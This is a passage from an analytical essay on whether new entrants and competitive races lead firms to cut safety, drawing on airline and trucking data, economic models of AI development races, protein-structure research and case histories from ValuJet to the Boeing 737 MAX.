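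GAO found that new airlines had 5.4 incidents per 100,000 departures in their first year, almost exactly the average for established airlines. The rate rose to 9.5 in the second year and 10.8 in the third, then fell to 8.4 in the fourth and 5.5 in the fifth. Enforcement actions peaked in the second year. Inexperience alone doesn't explain this pattern, because if it did, new airlines should have done worst in their first year and improved from then on.

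FAA officials suggested to GAO that the newcomers had expanded their fleets faster than their ability to train staff and maintain aircraft. That would explain the timing, since an airline with a handful of planes may cope well in its first year and then struggle as it expands. ValuJet, for example, grew from 2 aircraft to 47 in about two years before its fatal crash in 1996.

However, the officials' explanation was a theory, and GAO did not compare fast-growing airlines with slow-growing ones. The rate may also have fallen in later years because weaker airlines went out of business, leaving better ones in the fourth- and fifth-year averages. The figures also do not follow the same set of airlines throughout, because an airline that began in 1986 contributes only its fifth year and one that began in 1994 only its first. For the large airlines, the rate was highest in the fourth year, but that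 peak is based on five incidents.

Growth can strain established airlines too. An earlier GAO report with the same main title, *Aviation Safety*, describes existing airlines that had trouble complying with safety rules because of rapid growth, at a time when the FAA was giving priority to certifying new airlines. An entrant is more likely to multiply its fleet in a couple of years, but a regulator worried about growth would have reason to watch any fast-growing airline.

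### A much larger sample from trucking

In trucking, the samples are large enough that chance hardly affects the results. *New Entrant Training and Testing* (Stowe, 2024) presents an analysis by the federal truck safety regulator, which compared 174,247 firms that had recently completed its programme for new entrants with 696,988 randomly selected firms of similar size that were not new entrants. In the two years after completing the programme, the newer firms had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, while the comparison firms had 4.26. For fatal crashes, the rates were 0.26 and 0.14.

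A crash rate per vehicle doesn't account for how far each vehicle travels. If the newer firms' trucks drove twice as far, their crash rate per mile would be about the same as the older firms'. Matching firms by size also doesn't account for what they carry, which roads they use or whether they drive mainly within cities or between them. A new firm hauling freight across the country could have the same number of trucks as an old building company that drives a few miles to each site.

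Errors in the official register could widen the gap further. *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat* (Wright, 2000) noted that an unknown share of registered firms were no longer active, particularly among the experienced ones. Inactive firms have no crashes, so including them would make the experienced group look safer than it is. *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), from the Volpe Center, a research centre in the US Department of Transportation, warned that many firms' vehicle counts were out of date. A new firm that registered with two trucks and now has six would appear to have three times its true crash rate. The register may have improved by 2015–20, but such errors could account for part of the twofold difference.

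Earlier researchers measured crashes per mile travelled and found a smaller gap, or no clear pattern. The Volpe Center's *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000) summarises a 1988 study in which Corsi and Fanara found 0.81 crashes per million miles at firms with up to about three years of experience, 0.62 at firms with three to six years, and 0.55 at older ones. They called this a "safety learning curve". The Volpe Center tried to confirm the result with data from 23,575 safety reviews between 1993 and 1997. Firms with more than eight years of experience had the lowest crash rate per mile, but the newest firms did not have the highest, and the rate did not fall steadily with age. The oldest firms had slightly more crashes per vehicle than the newest.

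The same study found a much clearer learning curve in how well firms followed safety rules. Breaches of the most serious safety-management rules fell from 128.8 per 1,000 drivers in a firm's first year to 33.4 in the next two years and 3.3 after eight years. Serious breaches of the rules for drivers also fell steadily. Firms may learn to pass inspections faster than they learn to avoid crashes. Late registration may also hide some of the effect of inexperience on crashes, because it causes experienced firms to be counted as new. The Volpe Center surveyed new registrants and found that many, especially businesses that carry their own goods, had already been operating for some time.

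Wright tried again with a federal scoring system that ranks firms against each other. Among the firms with a crash score, 47.7% of the new ones fell into the worst quarter, compared with 23.7% of the experienced ones. But the system gave crash scores only to firms with at least two crashes, so the comparison left out new firms with one crash or none, which could have had good records. Most new firms had one or two trucks, and a firm that small with two crashes will almost always rank badly.

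The newer firms' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022, according to Stowe. The number of new firms also grew, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that each firm became more dangerous. FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers* describes a surge in registrations around the pandemic and preliminary data showing more crashes among firms that had entered since 2018.

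### Inexperience or low spending

Hardly any of these studies measured what firms spent on safety. Kanafani and Keeler compared maintenance budgets and, according to Savage, found weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more than established ones. That counts against the idea that new airlines skimped on maintenance in the early 1980s, though some may have spent more because they had bought old planes that needed more repairs.

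The trucking inspections also point to inexperience. Wright found that new firms did much worse than experienced ones on driver violations, but only somewhat worse on vehicle condition. If lack of money were the main problem, worn brakes and tyres should probably show up at least as clearly as driver violations.

Most Canadian and Mexican trucking firms already had experience at home when they registered to operate in the United States. In roadside inspections of vehicles, 8.6% of newly registered Canadian firms fell into the worst quarter, about the same as the 7.0% of Canadian firms that had registered earlier. In driver inspections, the figures were 50.3% and 35.0%. Mexican firms also showed no gap for vehicles and a clear one for drivers. Since these firms already knew how to run trucks, the gap in driver inspections probably arose because the new registrants were still learning American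 rules. A firm that enters from another market may still have things to learn, even if it brings good equipment and years of practice.

Training seems to help, too. Stowe reports that in a 2005–06 trial, new firms in Montana that received half a day of instruction had roughly 0.06 crashes per driver, compared with 0.112 for other new firms. If half a day of instruction can make that much difference, many of the crashes probably came from a lack of knowledge. But firms that agree to training may be more careful to begin with.

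Other evidence fits low spending as well as it fits inexperience. Corsi and Fanara found that only 17% of the newest trucking firms had a safety training programme for drivers, compared with 34% of the oldest. Managers of the new firms without one might not have known they needed it, or might have decided not to pay for it. In their report on the Montana trials, Goettee, Spiegel and colleagues suggest that new firms may perform worse because very small firms lack resources. The airlines' pilot-error figures are ambiguous in the same way. Experienced pilots usually cost more to hire, so an airline may lack experience because it chose to save money on wages or training.

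New firms also choose how fast to grow. An airline gives up sales for safety when it waits to add aircraft until it has trained enough mechanics. If it doesn't wait, it may be under-investing even with a generous maintenance budget for each plane. The FAA officials believed that fast growth caused the rise in incidents in the second and third years. If they were right, some of what looks like inexperience was a decision to expand too soon. Inexperience is probably the better explanation for new trucking firms' rule-breaking, which falls steeply after the first year. For crashes, the evidence does not show how much each cause contributes. A researcher would need to compare new firms that spent similar amounts but grew at different speeds, and none of these studies did that.

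## Cutting tests short to release first

Even a firm with plenty to lose and experienced staff may release a product too early if delay would hurt its business too much. While it tests, a rival can win customers who might never switch back. Delay can hurt an entrant more or less than an incumbent, and one firm's early release can change the other's decision.

### When a firm skips a test

Suppose a product is unsafe with probability u, a test would catch the fault with probability q, and an unsafe release would cost the firm L. The test saves the firm u × q × L on average, so the firm skips it when the delay would cost more than that. With u = 5%, q = 60% and L = $200 million, the test is worth $6 million. This assumes the test raises no false alarms and the firm can cheaply fix any fault it finds.

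If the delay would cost an entrant $10 million and an incumbent $4 million, the entrant skips the test and the incumbent runs it. But once the entrant launches, the incumbent loses customers while it waits. If that raises the incumbent's cost of delay to $8 million, it skips the test too. A researcher who compared the two firms at that point would find no difference in their testing, although the entrant started the rush.

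Skipping a test is under-investment only if the test would have been worth the delay to society as a whole. Much of what a firm loses by waiting is profit that goes to a rival instead. If $7 million of the $10 million the entrant would lose by waiting goes to the incumbent, and customers lose little from the delay, the delay costs society about $3 million. If an accident would do at least $200 million of harm, the test prevents at least $6 million of expected harm, so the entrant should have run it.

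Firms can also shorten tests. Suppose each week of testing catches half the remaining faults. With the same u and L, the first week saves the firm $5 million, the second $2.5 million and the third $1.25 million. A firm that loses $1 million for each week of delay tests for three weeks and has about a 0.6% chance of an unsafe release. A firm that loses $4 million a week tests for only one week and has a 2.5% chance.

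An entrant that can lose only $30 million has less reason to test, since the original test is worth just $0.9 million to it. Inexperience gives an entrant more reason to test. If its product has a 10% chance of being unsafe and it has the full $200 million at stake, the test is worth $12 million, so the entrant should accept the $10 million cost of delay in its own interest. It may still skip the test if it doesn't realise how likely its staff are to make mistakes.

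### Whether incumbents hurry less or more

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because the monopolist gives up profit it already earns. Suppose a new product would earn $10 million a month for whichever firm released it. Delaying release by a month for testing would cost an entrant the full $10 million, but it would cost an incumbent only $4 million if the new product would replace an older one that earns the incumbent $6 million a month.

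The entrant's launch weakens this effect because it takes sales from the old product whether or not the incumbent releases anything. Suppose the old product now earns $1 million a month, while the incumbent's new product could still earn $7 million. Each month of waiting costs the incumbent that $6 million difference, and the entrant also permanently takes customers worth $2 million to the incumbent. Delay now costs the incumbent $8 million a month, enough to make it skip the test.

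Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist can have more reason to hurry than an entrant if moving first would keep the entrant out. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 million a year alone, but competition would leave it with $40 million and the entrant with $30 million. Being first is then worth $60 million a year to the incumbent and $30 million to the entrant. The incumbent has more to gain whenever the two competing firms would together earn less than the incumbent earns alone.

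Gilbert and Newbery wrote about patents, which can legally exclude a rival. An AI company that releases a chatbot first can't stop others from releasing theirs, so its advantage lasts only if early customers stay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons they might. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, a personalised assistant is inconvenient to replace, and a company with the best internal models may build the next ones faster. But the paper cites work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the advantage from users' data may be weaker where rivals can get the same data or where more data soon stops helping.

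An incumbent therefore probably hurries less than an entrant when it feels safe from competition, and more than an entrant when releasing early could secure the market. Neither argument is a general reason to expect entrants to test less.

### Premature release and fear of missing out

Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. The value of testing in their model is again the product of u, q and L. They add a first-mover advantage, so if one firm releases early and the other follows, the early firm keeps more than half of the market.

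To illustrate their result, suppose the whole market earns $100 million per period, releasing an unsafe product costs $1 billion, and the chance that a product is unsafe is 10%. Testing is perfect, and either both firms' products are safe or neither is. A lone firm that releases without testing can expect to lose $10 million in the first period, because its expected earnings are $90 million (90% of $100 million) and its expected cost is $100 million (10% of $1 billion). If both firms release without testing, they share the loss. Together they would therefore make more money if both tested first. But each firm also considers the extra customers it would have later if it released early.

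| Market share an early firm keeps | Later gain from releasing early ($m) | Net gain if the rival waits ($m) | Net gain if the rival releases ($m) | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 4.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 | Both test |
| 60% | 9 | −1 | 4 | Both test or both rush |
| 65% | 13.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | Both rush |

At 65%, each firm releases early whatever its rival does. At 60%, neither firm wants to go first, but each will release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too soon.

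Firms are more likely to rush when their products are similar. If an early firm keeps 62% of the market, its later gain is about $9.7 million when the two products' risks are independent and $10.8 million when they are identical. The gain exceeds the $10 million first-period loss only when the risks are identical. It is larger in that case because being early helps a firm only if it later faces a working rival, and similar products are more likely to both be safe. This may matter for AI because many products build on the same few models.

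Firms can also release too late. If testing is unreliable and the products are similar, each firm may wait to see whether the other's product proves safe, even though the two would earn more in total by releasing early. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, a test catches 60% of faults and the products' risks have a correlation of 0.5. A clean test lowers that chance to about 4%. If the rival's product has also proved safe, it drops to about 2%, but if the rival's product has failed, it rises to about 33%.

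A late entrant gets some of this information without testing. If an incumbent has already sold a similar product safely, the chance that the entrant's product is unsafe is 5% before the entrant runs any test, and the test is worth half as much. So the entrant can reasonably test less than the incumbent did, provided the products really are similar and the incumbent's record is long enough to reveal the fault.

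### Whether more competitors make every firm less careful

In most models of AI races, work on performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while work on safety lowers the risk of disaster, a trade-off described in *Information Hazards in AI Races*. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies this trade-off to firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In its model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the industry devotes more of the pool to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

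In that model, an entrant can make the market more dangerous even if it is as careful as its rivals, because its arrival gives every firm a reason to hurry. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

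Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race among three laboratories, from the point when AI automates software engineering for AI research to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

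In Gan's model, laboratories race for two reasons. Each wants the prize for finishing first, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. Removing the contest for the prize before addressing the second reason closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partway.

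In Gan's model, each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, as long as the total danger at a given speed does not depend on their number. If each new laboratory adds danger, the others may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan holds each laboratory's safety effort fixed, so these results concern speed and provide little evidence about safety budgets.

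Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A firm has less reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same.

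The strongest contrary result is Tsoy's finding that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and win it business. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Suppose two agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and each has costs equal to half the highest price a customer would pay. If one cuts its costs by a tenth through better safety, and the fees for the underlying model stay the same, its profit rises by about 36% and its rival's falls by about 13%.

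The results differ largely because, in Tsoy's model, safeguards cost money but take no time, and no firm wins a prize for releasing first. Competition could therefore make a firm spend more on safeguards that don't delay a release, such as extra training data, while it cuts the tests that do.

### Firms that are behind

Most of these models help explain how competition could affect a whole market, but they cannot show whether entrants are less careful than incumbents, because they treat the competitors as identical. Choi and colleagues state that their model "assumes homogeneous firms." Gan's laboratories have the same technology and contribute equally to the danger, and Tsoy's competing firms have the same costs. The results from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concern the number of firms and the resources each has, and their model does not give newcomers different incentives from established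 firms.

Models with a leader and a laggard are closer to the case of an entrant racing an incumbent. Suppose the winner of a race earns $500 million, and skipping the $6 million test would raise the laggard's chance of winning by 2 percentage points and the leader's by 0.8. Skipping gains the laggard $10 million and the leader $4 million. Only the laggard's gain exceeds $6 million, so only the laggard skips the test. If the laggard were so far behind that skipping added only half a point, worth $2.5 million, it would test as well. A laggard is therefore most likely to gamble when the shortcut gives it a realistic chance of catching up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examined this kind of gamble in a 2022 model of technology races between countries.

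Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager used a 2023 model to study which developer a government should subsidise to reduce the risk of disaster. In the model, subsidising the more productive developer was often better for overall safety than subsidising its rival, which is a reason for caution about helping entrants catch up when the incumbent is more productive. Subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduced safety.

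There is also some experimental evidence about laggards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game devised by Domingos and Han. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which costs money and moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ends, the leader wins a prize, but each unsafe choice a company has made raises its risk of losing everything it earned.

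*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development. It tested whether their choices depended mainly on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. Companies have boards, lawyers and customers, which the players did not, so the size of the effect could be very different in a real market.

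The evidence about laggards applies to entrants only when they are behind, and a start-up can enter with the best product on the market. An incumbent can also fall behind and take risks to catch up.

### Races to publish protein structures

The best measurements of how racing affects careful work come from science. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its work risks publishing second. The biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and uses its own software to check the quality of each structure.

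To find a protein's structure, a biologist grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient modelling usually give a better structure. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the model fits data that the biologist set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. This excludes the months spent growing crystals, so they treat their speed results more cautiously.

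Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public. This misses cases where a scientist feared competition that never came. They therefore also used facts known before the work began to estimate each protein's "potential," meaning how often other scientists would probably cite its structure. Proteins with higher potential should attract more competitors.

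The analysis covered 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. Among those from university and industry laboratories, low-potential proteins (the 10th percentile) had about a 6% chance of being in a race, and high-potential proteins (the 90th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in one. Biologists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

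Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work with. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein had a better test, using the roughly one-fifth of structures that came from publicly funded structural-genomics groups. These groups aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and cared less about being first. Only 19% of their structures led to a publication, compared with 83% of the others. If difficulty explained the lower quality of important structures, the groups' work should have shown the same decline.

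Quality fell much less with a protein's potential in the structural-genomics groups than in the other laboratories. The two kinds of laboratory produced structures of similar quality for unimportant proteins, where scientists have little reason to race, but the gap grew as potential increased. The last row of the table subtracts the structural-genomics pattern from that of the other laboratories, which leaves the part that Hill and Stein attribute to competition.

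| High-potential compared with low-potential proteins | Time to finish | Quality (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University and industry laboratories | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same lead scientist's projects | No statistically clear difference | 0.5 lower |
| After subtracting the structural-genomics pattern | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |

A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would take a typical structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom third. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, since the structural-genomics groups probably felt some competition too. They also compared projects by the same scientist, which makes it unlikely that the drop comes from careless scientists choosing the important proteins.

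The structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average than other laboratories, but this comparison is misleading as evidence against the idea that racing makes people hurry. Most of the groups never wrote a paper, while other scientists usually waited until they had a draft. The groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the other laboratories did the opposite.

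Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that this was very unlikely. Biologists told to imagine a likely competitor expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks than the others, scoring 3.4% lower on the survey's index. The drops were somewhat larger for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. The biologists may have overstated how careful they would be, but because Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, the difficulty of the project can't explain the difference. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences, competition shortened the planned time in every field.

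Together, these results are good evidence that people shorten careful work when they fear that a rival will finish first. They do not show whether newcomers do this more than incumbents. Hill and Stein's model has two identical scientists, neither of whom knows who started first, and they mainly compare projects rather than new and established laboratories. The quality of a protein structure is also only a rough stand-in for safety, because a biologist who publishes a poor structure can lose credit but doesn't face damages for injuring a customer.

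Later teams replaced many of the rushed structures with better ones, closing about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. This was expensive because a team usually had to start again by growing new crystals. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that the replacements cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion from 1971 onwards. An AI company can often correct a released product for less, which makes an early release more tempting, but the correction does not help people whom the first version has already harmed.

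## Five accident and recall histories

Unlike accident rates, official investigations and lawsuits sometimes reveal what a company knew about a danger and why it carried on. The evidence on ValuJet, Bayer, Samsung, Ford and Boeing varies a lot in quality, but each company was trying to win customers from a strong rival.

All five cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often companies cut corners. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies rush a product, and a rushed product has a 10% chance of causing a disaster while any other has a 1% chance. On average, the rushed products will cause 3 disasters and the others 0.7. A researcher who studied only the disasters would find rushing in about 80% of them, although only 30% of companies rushed. The researcher would also miss the 27 companies that rushed without causing a disaster.

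Hindsight adds to the problem. Large projects produce so many e-mails that some will contain warnings even if the product turns out to be safe. The congressional committee that investigated Boeing received about 600,000 pages of records, and few people search the files of a successful aircraft so thoroughly. It therefore helps to check whether rivals under similar pressure avoided disaster.

### ValuJet and its maintenance contractor

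ValuJet was a true start-up that began flying in October 1993. FlightGlobal described it as a low-fare competitor to Delta, the dominant airline in its home town, Atlanta. On 11 May 1996, one of ValuJet's jets caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, traces the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. These canisters supply oxygen to passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech, ValuJet's maintenance contractor, had handed them over without packing or labelling them properly. The NTSB blamed SabreTech for this, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractors, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

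The FAA already knew that ValuJet was struggling to supervise its own operations. At a House hearing in June 1996, Senator William Cohen described a February memo in which the FAA told ValuJet's president that the airline had no structure in place to handle its rapid growth. Also in February, three FAA inspectors recommended that the agency consider making ValuJet prove again that it was fit to fly. Representative James Oberstar said their memo never reached the head of the FAA. The agency did begin a special review that month, and ValuJet agreed to slow its growth.

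On 2 May, nine days before the crash, the US transport department completed a comparison of low-cost airlines. Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* reports that ValuJet had 3.06 accidents per 100,000 departures, while 14 other low-cost airlines had a combined rate of 0.43. Only Tower Air had a higher rate than ValuJet. Aviation Week's *DOT Report Shows ValuJet Had Worst New-Entrant Accident Rate* ranks ValuJet last among the low-cost newcomers, perhaps because Tower Air, which dated from the early 1980s, was not counted as one.

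There were only five of these accidents, some of them minor, according to a passage from the analysis in Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). Five accidents at ValuJet's rate imply about 163,000 departures. At the other carriers' rate, an airline would average about 0.7 accidents over that many flights, and the chance of five or more would be less than one in a thousand. Singling out one of the worst of 15 airlines makes such a result more likely to arise by chance, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

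The FAA released the comparison only after the crash. On 14 May, its administrator, David Hinson, denied to a Senate committee that low-cost airlines were less safe than the major ones, FlightGlobal reported. The committee's chairman later demanded to know why Hinson had not mentioned the comparison, according to Aviation Week's *Called on the Carpet*. A later FAA report found "little difference" in safety between groups of airlines, which could be true even if ValuJet itself was dangerous.

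ValuJet could probably have afforded to watch its contractors more closely. Time reported that it made a profit of $67.8 million in 1995 on sales of $367.8 million, a margin of 18%. Its low fares and fast growth suggest that competition played a role, but this is an inference. The February memo is about growth, and an airline can grow too fast without pressure from a close rival.

The FAA grounded ValuJet in June. The order listed 34 incidents, at least 13 of which had happened before the crash. Other low-fare start-ups also lost passengers over the next two months, and the president of one told FlightGlobal that starting an airline would now take much more time and money. ValuJet's loss at stake did not include this harm to other entrants.

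### Bayer's weak statin

Bayer was a large and very old drug company when it entered the market for statins, which lower cholesterol. Five other statins were already on sale when it launched cerivastatin in the United States in February 1998. *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what followed, based on internal documents from a lawsuit against Bayer.

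Cerivastatin was weaker than its rivals at the doses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved. The highest of those doses lowered cholesterol only about as much as the lowest dose of atorvastatin, which Pfizer sold as Lipitor. Bayer therefore sought approval for higher doses to match its competitors.

Within about 100 days of cerivastatin's launch, Bayer had received seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle damage. Rhabdomyolysis is a breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure and death. Five of the six American patients had also taken gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. If 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in 220 million.

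Psaty and colleagues argue that Bayer could have tested the combination within weeks, with a three-day study. Bayer's label advised against the combination increasingly strongly but did not rule it out until December 1999, more than 18 months after the first reports. The company's own study of how the two drugs interact did not reach its safety committee until April 2001.

Bayer also learned that high doses were dangerous on their own. In July 1999, a trial of a 1.6 mg dose found severe signs of muscle damage in about 12% of patients. A company committee decided in August not to publish the results. In September, Bayer applied to sell a 0.8 mg dose, twice the highest dose then approved, and the FDA agreed the following July. By then, Bayer's own scientists had concluded that cerivastatin substantially raised the risk of rhabdomyolysis even in patients who took no gemfibrozil. Bayer withdrew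 the drug in August 2001.

By June 2001, the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis among American cerivastatin users, or 3.16 per million prescriptions. The combined rate for the other five statins was 0.09 per million. Atorvastatin is the most useful comparison because it was also a latecomer facing established rivals, approved only six months before cerivastatin. Yet it had 0.04 reported deaths per million prescriptions. Atorvastatin was already strong at low doses, so its maker did not have to raise the dose to compete. The weakness of Bayer's product seems to have mattered more than its late arrival.

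Bayer wanted higher doses because it needed to match stronger rivals. It's less clear that competition explains the slow warnings, since a company with no rivals would also lose sales by publicising a danger. Outside checks were also weak. Congress had barred the FDA from using the fees it collected from drug companies to monitor drugs after approval.

Psaty and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may give an incomplete picture because lawyers chose them as trial exhibits. Marwick (2003) reported in *Bayer is forced to release documents over withdrawal of cerivastatin* that Bayer had not volunteered them. The jury in that case found Bayer not liable, so Psaty and colleagues' account is a critical reading of the evidence, not a court's finding of negligence.

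### Samsung's two recalls

Samsung was the world's largest seller of smartphones in 2016, so it was a challenger only in the loose sense that it competed with Apple for buyers of the most expensive ones. It released the Galaxy Note 7 in August, several weeks before Apple's new iPhone.

Some batteries soon overheated and caught fire. Samsung blamed a minor manufacturing error and offered customers replacement phones, but some of those caught fire too. Samsung stopped production on 10 October, and three days later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of every Note 7 in the country. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* lists 96 American reports of overheating, including 13 burns and 47 cases of property damage. Twenty-three of the reports had arrived since the first US recall on 15 September.

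It is hard to tell whether Samsung tested the original phone too little. The expanded recall covered 1.9 million phones, according to IndustryWeek's *Expanded Samsung Note 7 US Recall Ordered* (2016), so Samsung had about one report of the fault for every 20,000 phones. A pre-launch trial with 1,000 people, lasting the same few weeks, would have had only about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. Cutting batteries open to look for defects might have worked better than a longer trial.

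The replacement phones are stronger evidence of haste. Samsung began handing them out before it fully understood the problem, and it later attributed the two sets of fires to different defects in batteries from two suppliers. Customers who accepted replacements also weren't taking refunds and buying the new iPhone, which went on sale the day after the first US recall. But this evidence of competitive pressure is circumstantial, because it relies on dates, not internal documents about Samsung's decisions.

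The CPSC can negotiate a recall but does not approve phones before companies sell them. Samsung got its repair wrong even though it had plenty to lose from a bad one. The second recall led it to cut its profit forecast for the quarter by $2.3 billion.

### The Ford Pinto and the popular story about it

Ford developed the Pinto to compete with small imported cars such as the Volkswagen Beetle. Ford was one of the largest American carmakers, but the Pinto was the first subcompact it built in North America. It was therefore something of an entrant in small cars, despite being an incumbent in the wider car market.

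A California appeal court, quoted by Gavin in *Belt Magazine*, found that design work on the Ford Pinto began in 1968 and that Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, was the project's "moving force." The case concerned Richard Grimshaw, a passenger in a Pinto who was severely burned when another car hit it from behind. The court described the Pinto as a "rush project" in which Ford settled the styling before much of the engineering. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with little space to absorb a collision, and the court found that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in considerably faster crashes.

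The court record supports the claims that Ford hurried the Pinto and could have made its fuel tank safer at low cost. Concluding that Ford left out the changes because of competition from imports requires some inference. Richard Epstein (1980), a law professor writing about Ford's criminal trial in Indiana over three deaths in a Pinto, mentions the accusation that Ford acted with undue haste to sell a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. Those limits would have made even small additions unwelcome. The Indiana jury acquitted Ford.

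Outside checks were weak here too. In 1968, the US road safety regulator proposed a standard for fuel leaks in crashes. The textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* points out that this standard could have delayed the Pinto's release. No federal standard for rear-end collisions was in force when Ford launched the car in 1970. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978.

The best-known account of the case, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), is partly wrong. It estimated that fires in Pintos had killed 500 to 900 people and reported that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed that the changes were not profitable. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The regulator had counted 27 deaths, a figure WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* also takes from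 Schwartz's paper. Pintos made up 1.9% of American cars in the mid-1970s and the same share of cars in fatal crashes involving fire. But Schwartz found that the Pinto was worse than other small cars in fatal fires after rear-end collisions.

Schwartz also showed that Ford prepared the famous analysis for the regulator, and that it concerned fuel leaks when any American car or light truck rolled over, not a decision about the Pinto's tank. Ford estimated that the changes would cost about $137 million, at $11 per vehicle, and bring benefits of about $50 million. Those benefits included 180 lives saved, valued at the regulator's figure of $200,000 each.

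Ford's analysis counted the harm to everyone, in line with the cost formula. Its weak point was the $200,000 value it put on a life. With a value of about $700,000, the changes would have been worth making. A company that counts every victim can therefore still under-invest if it puts too low a value on the harm.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing was an incumbent that had been delivering 737s for more than 40 years when its main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo in December 2010, with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. The evidence about Boeing's response is the best of the five cases. It comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on internal documents and interviews with Boeing managers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgements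 are those of one party.

In January 2011, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that the company would probably design a new small plane and was unlikely to put new engines on the 737. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines reportedly warned Boeing that the airline was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By the end of August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

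The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the plane into a dive.

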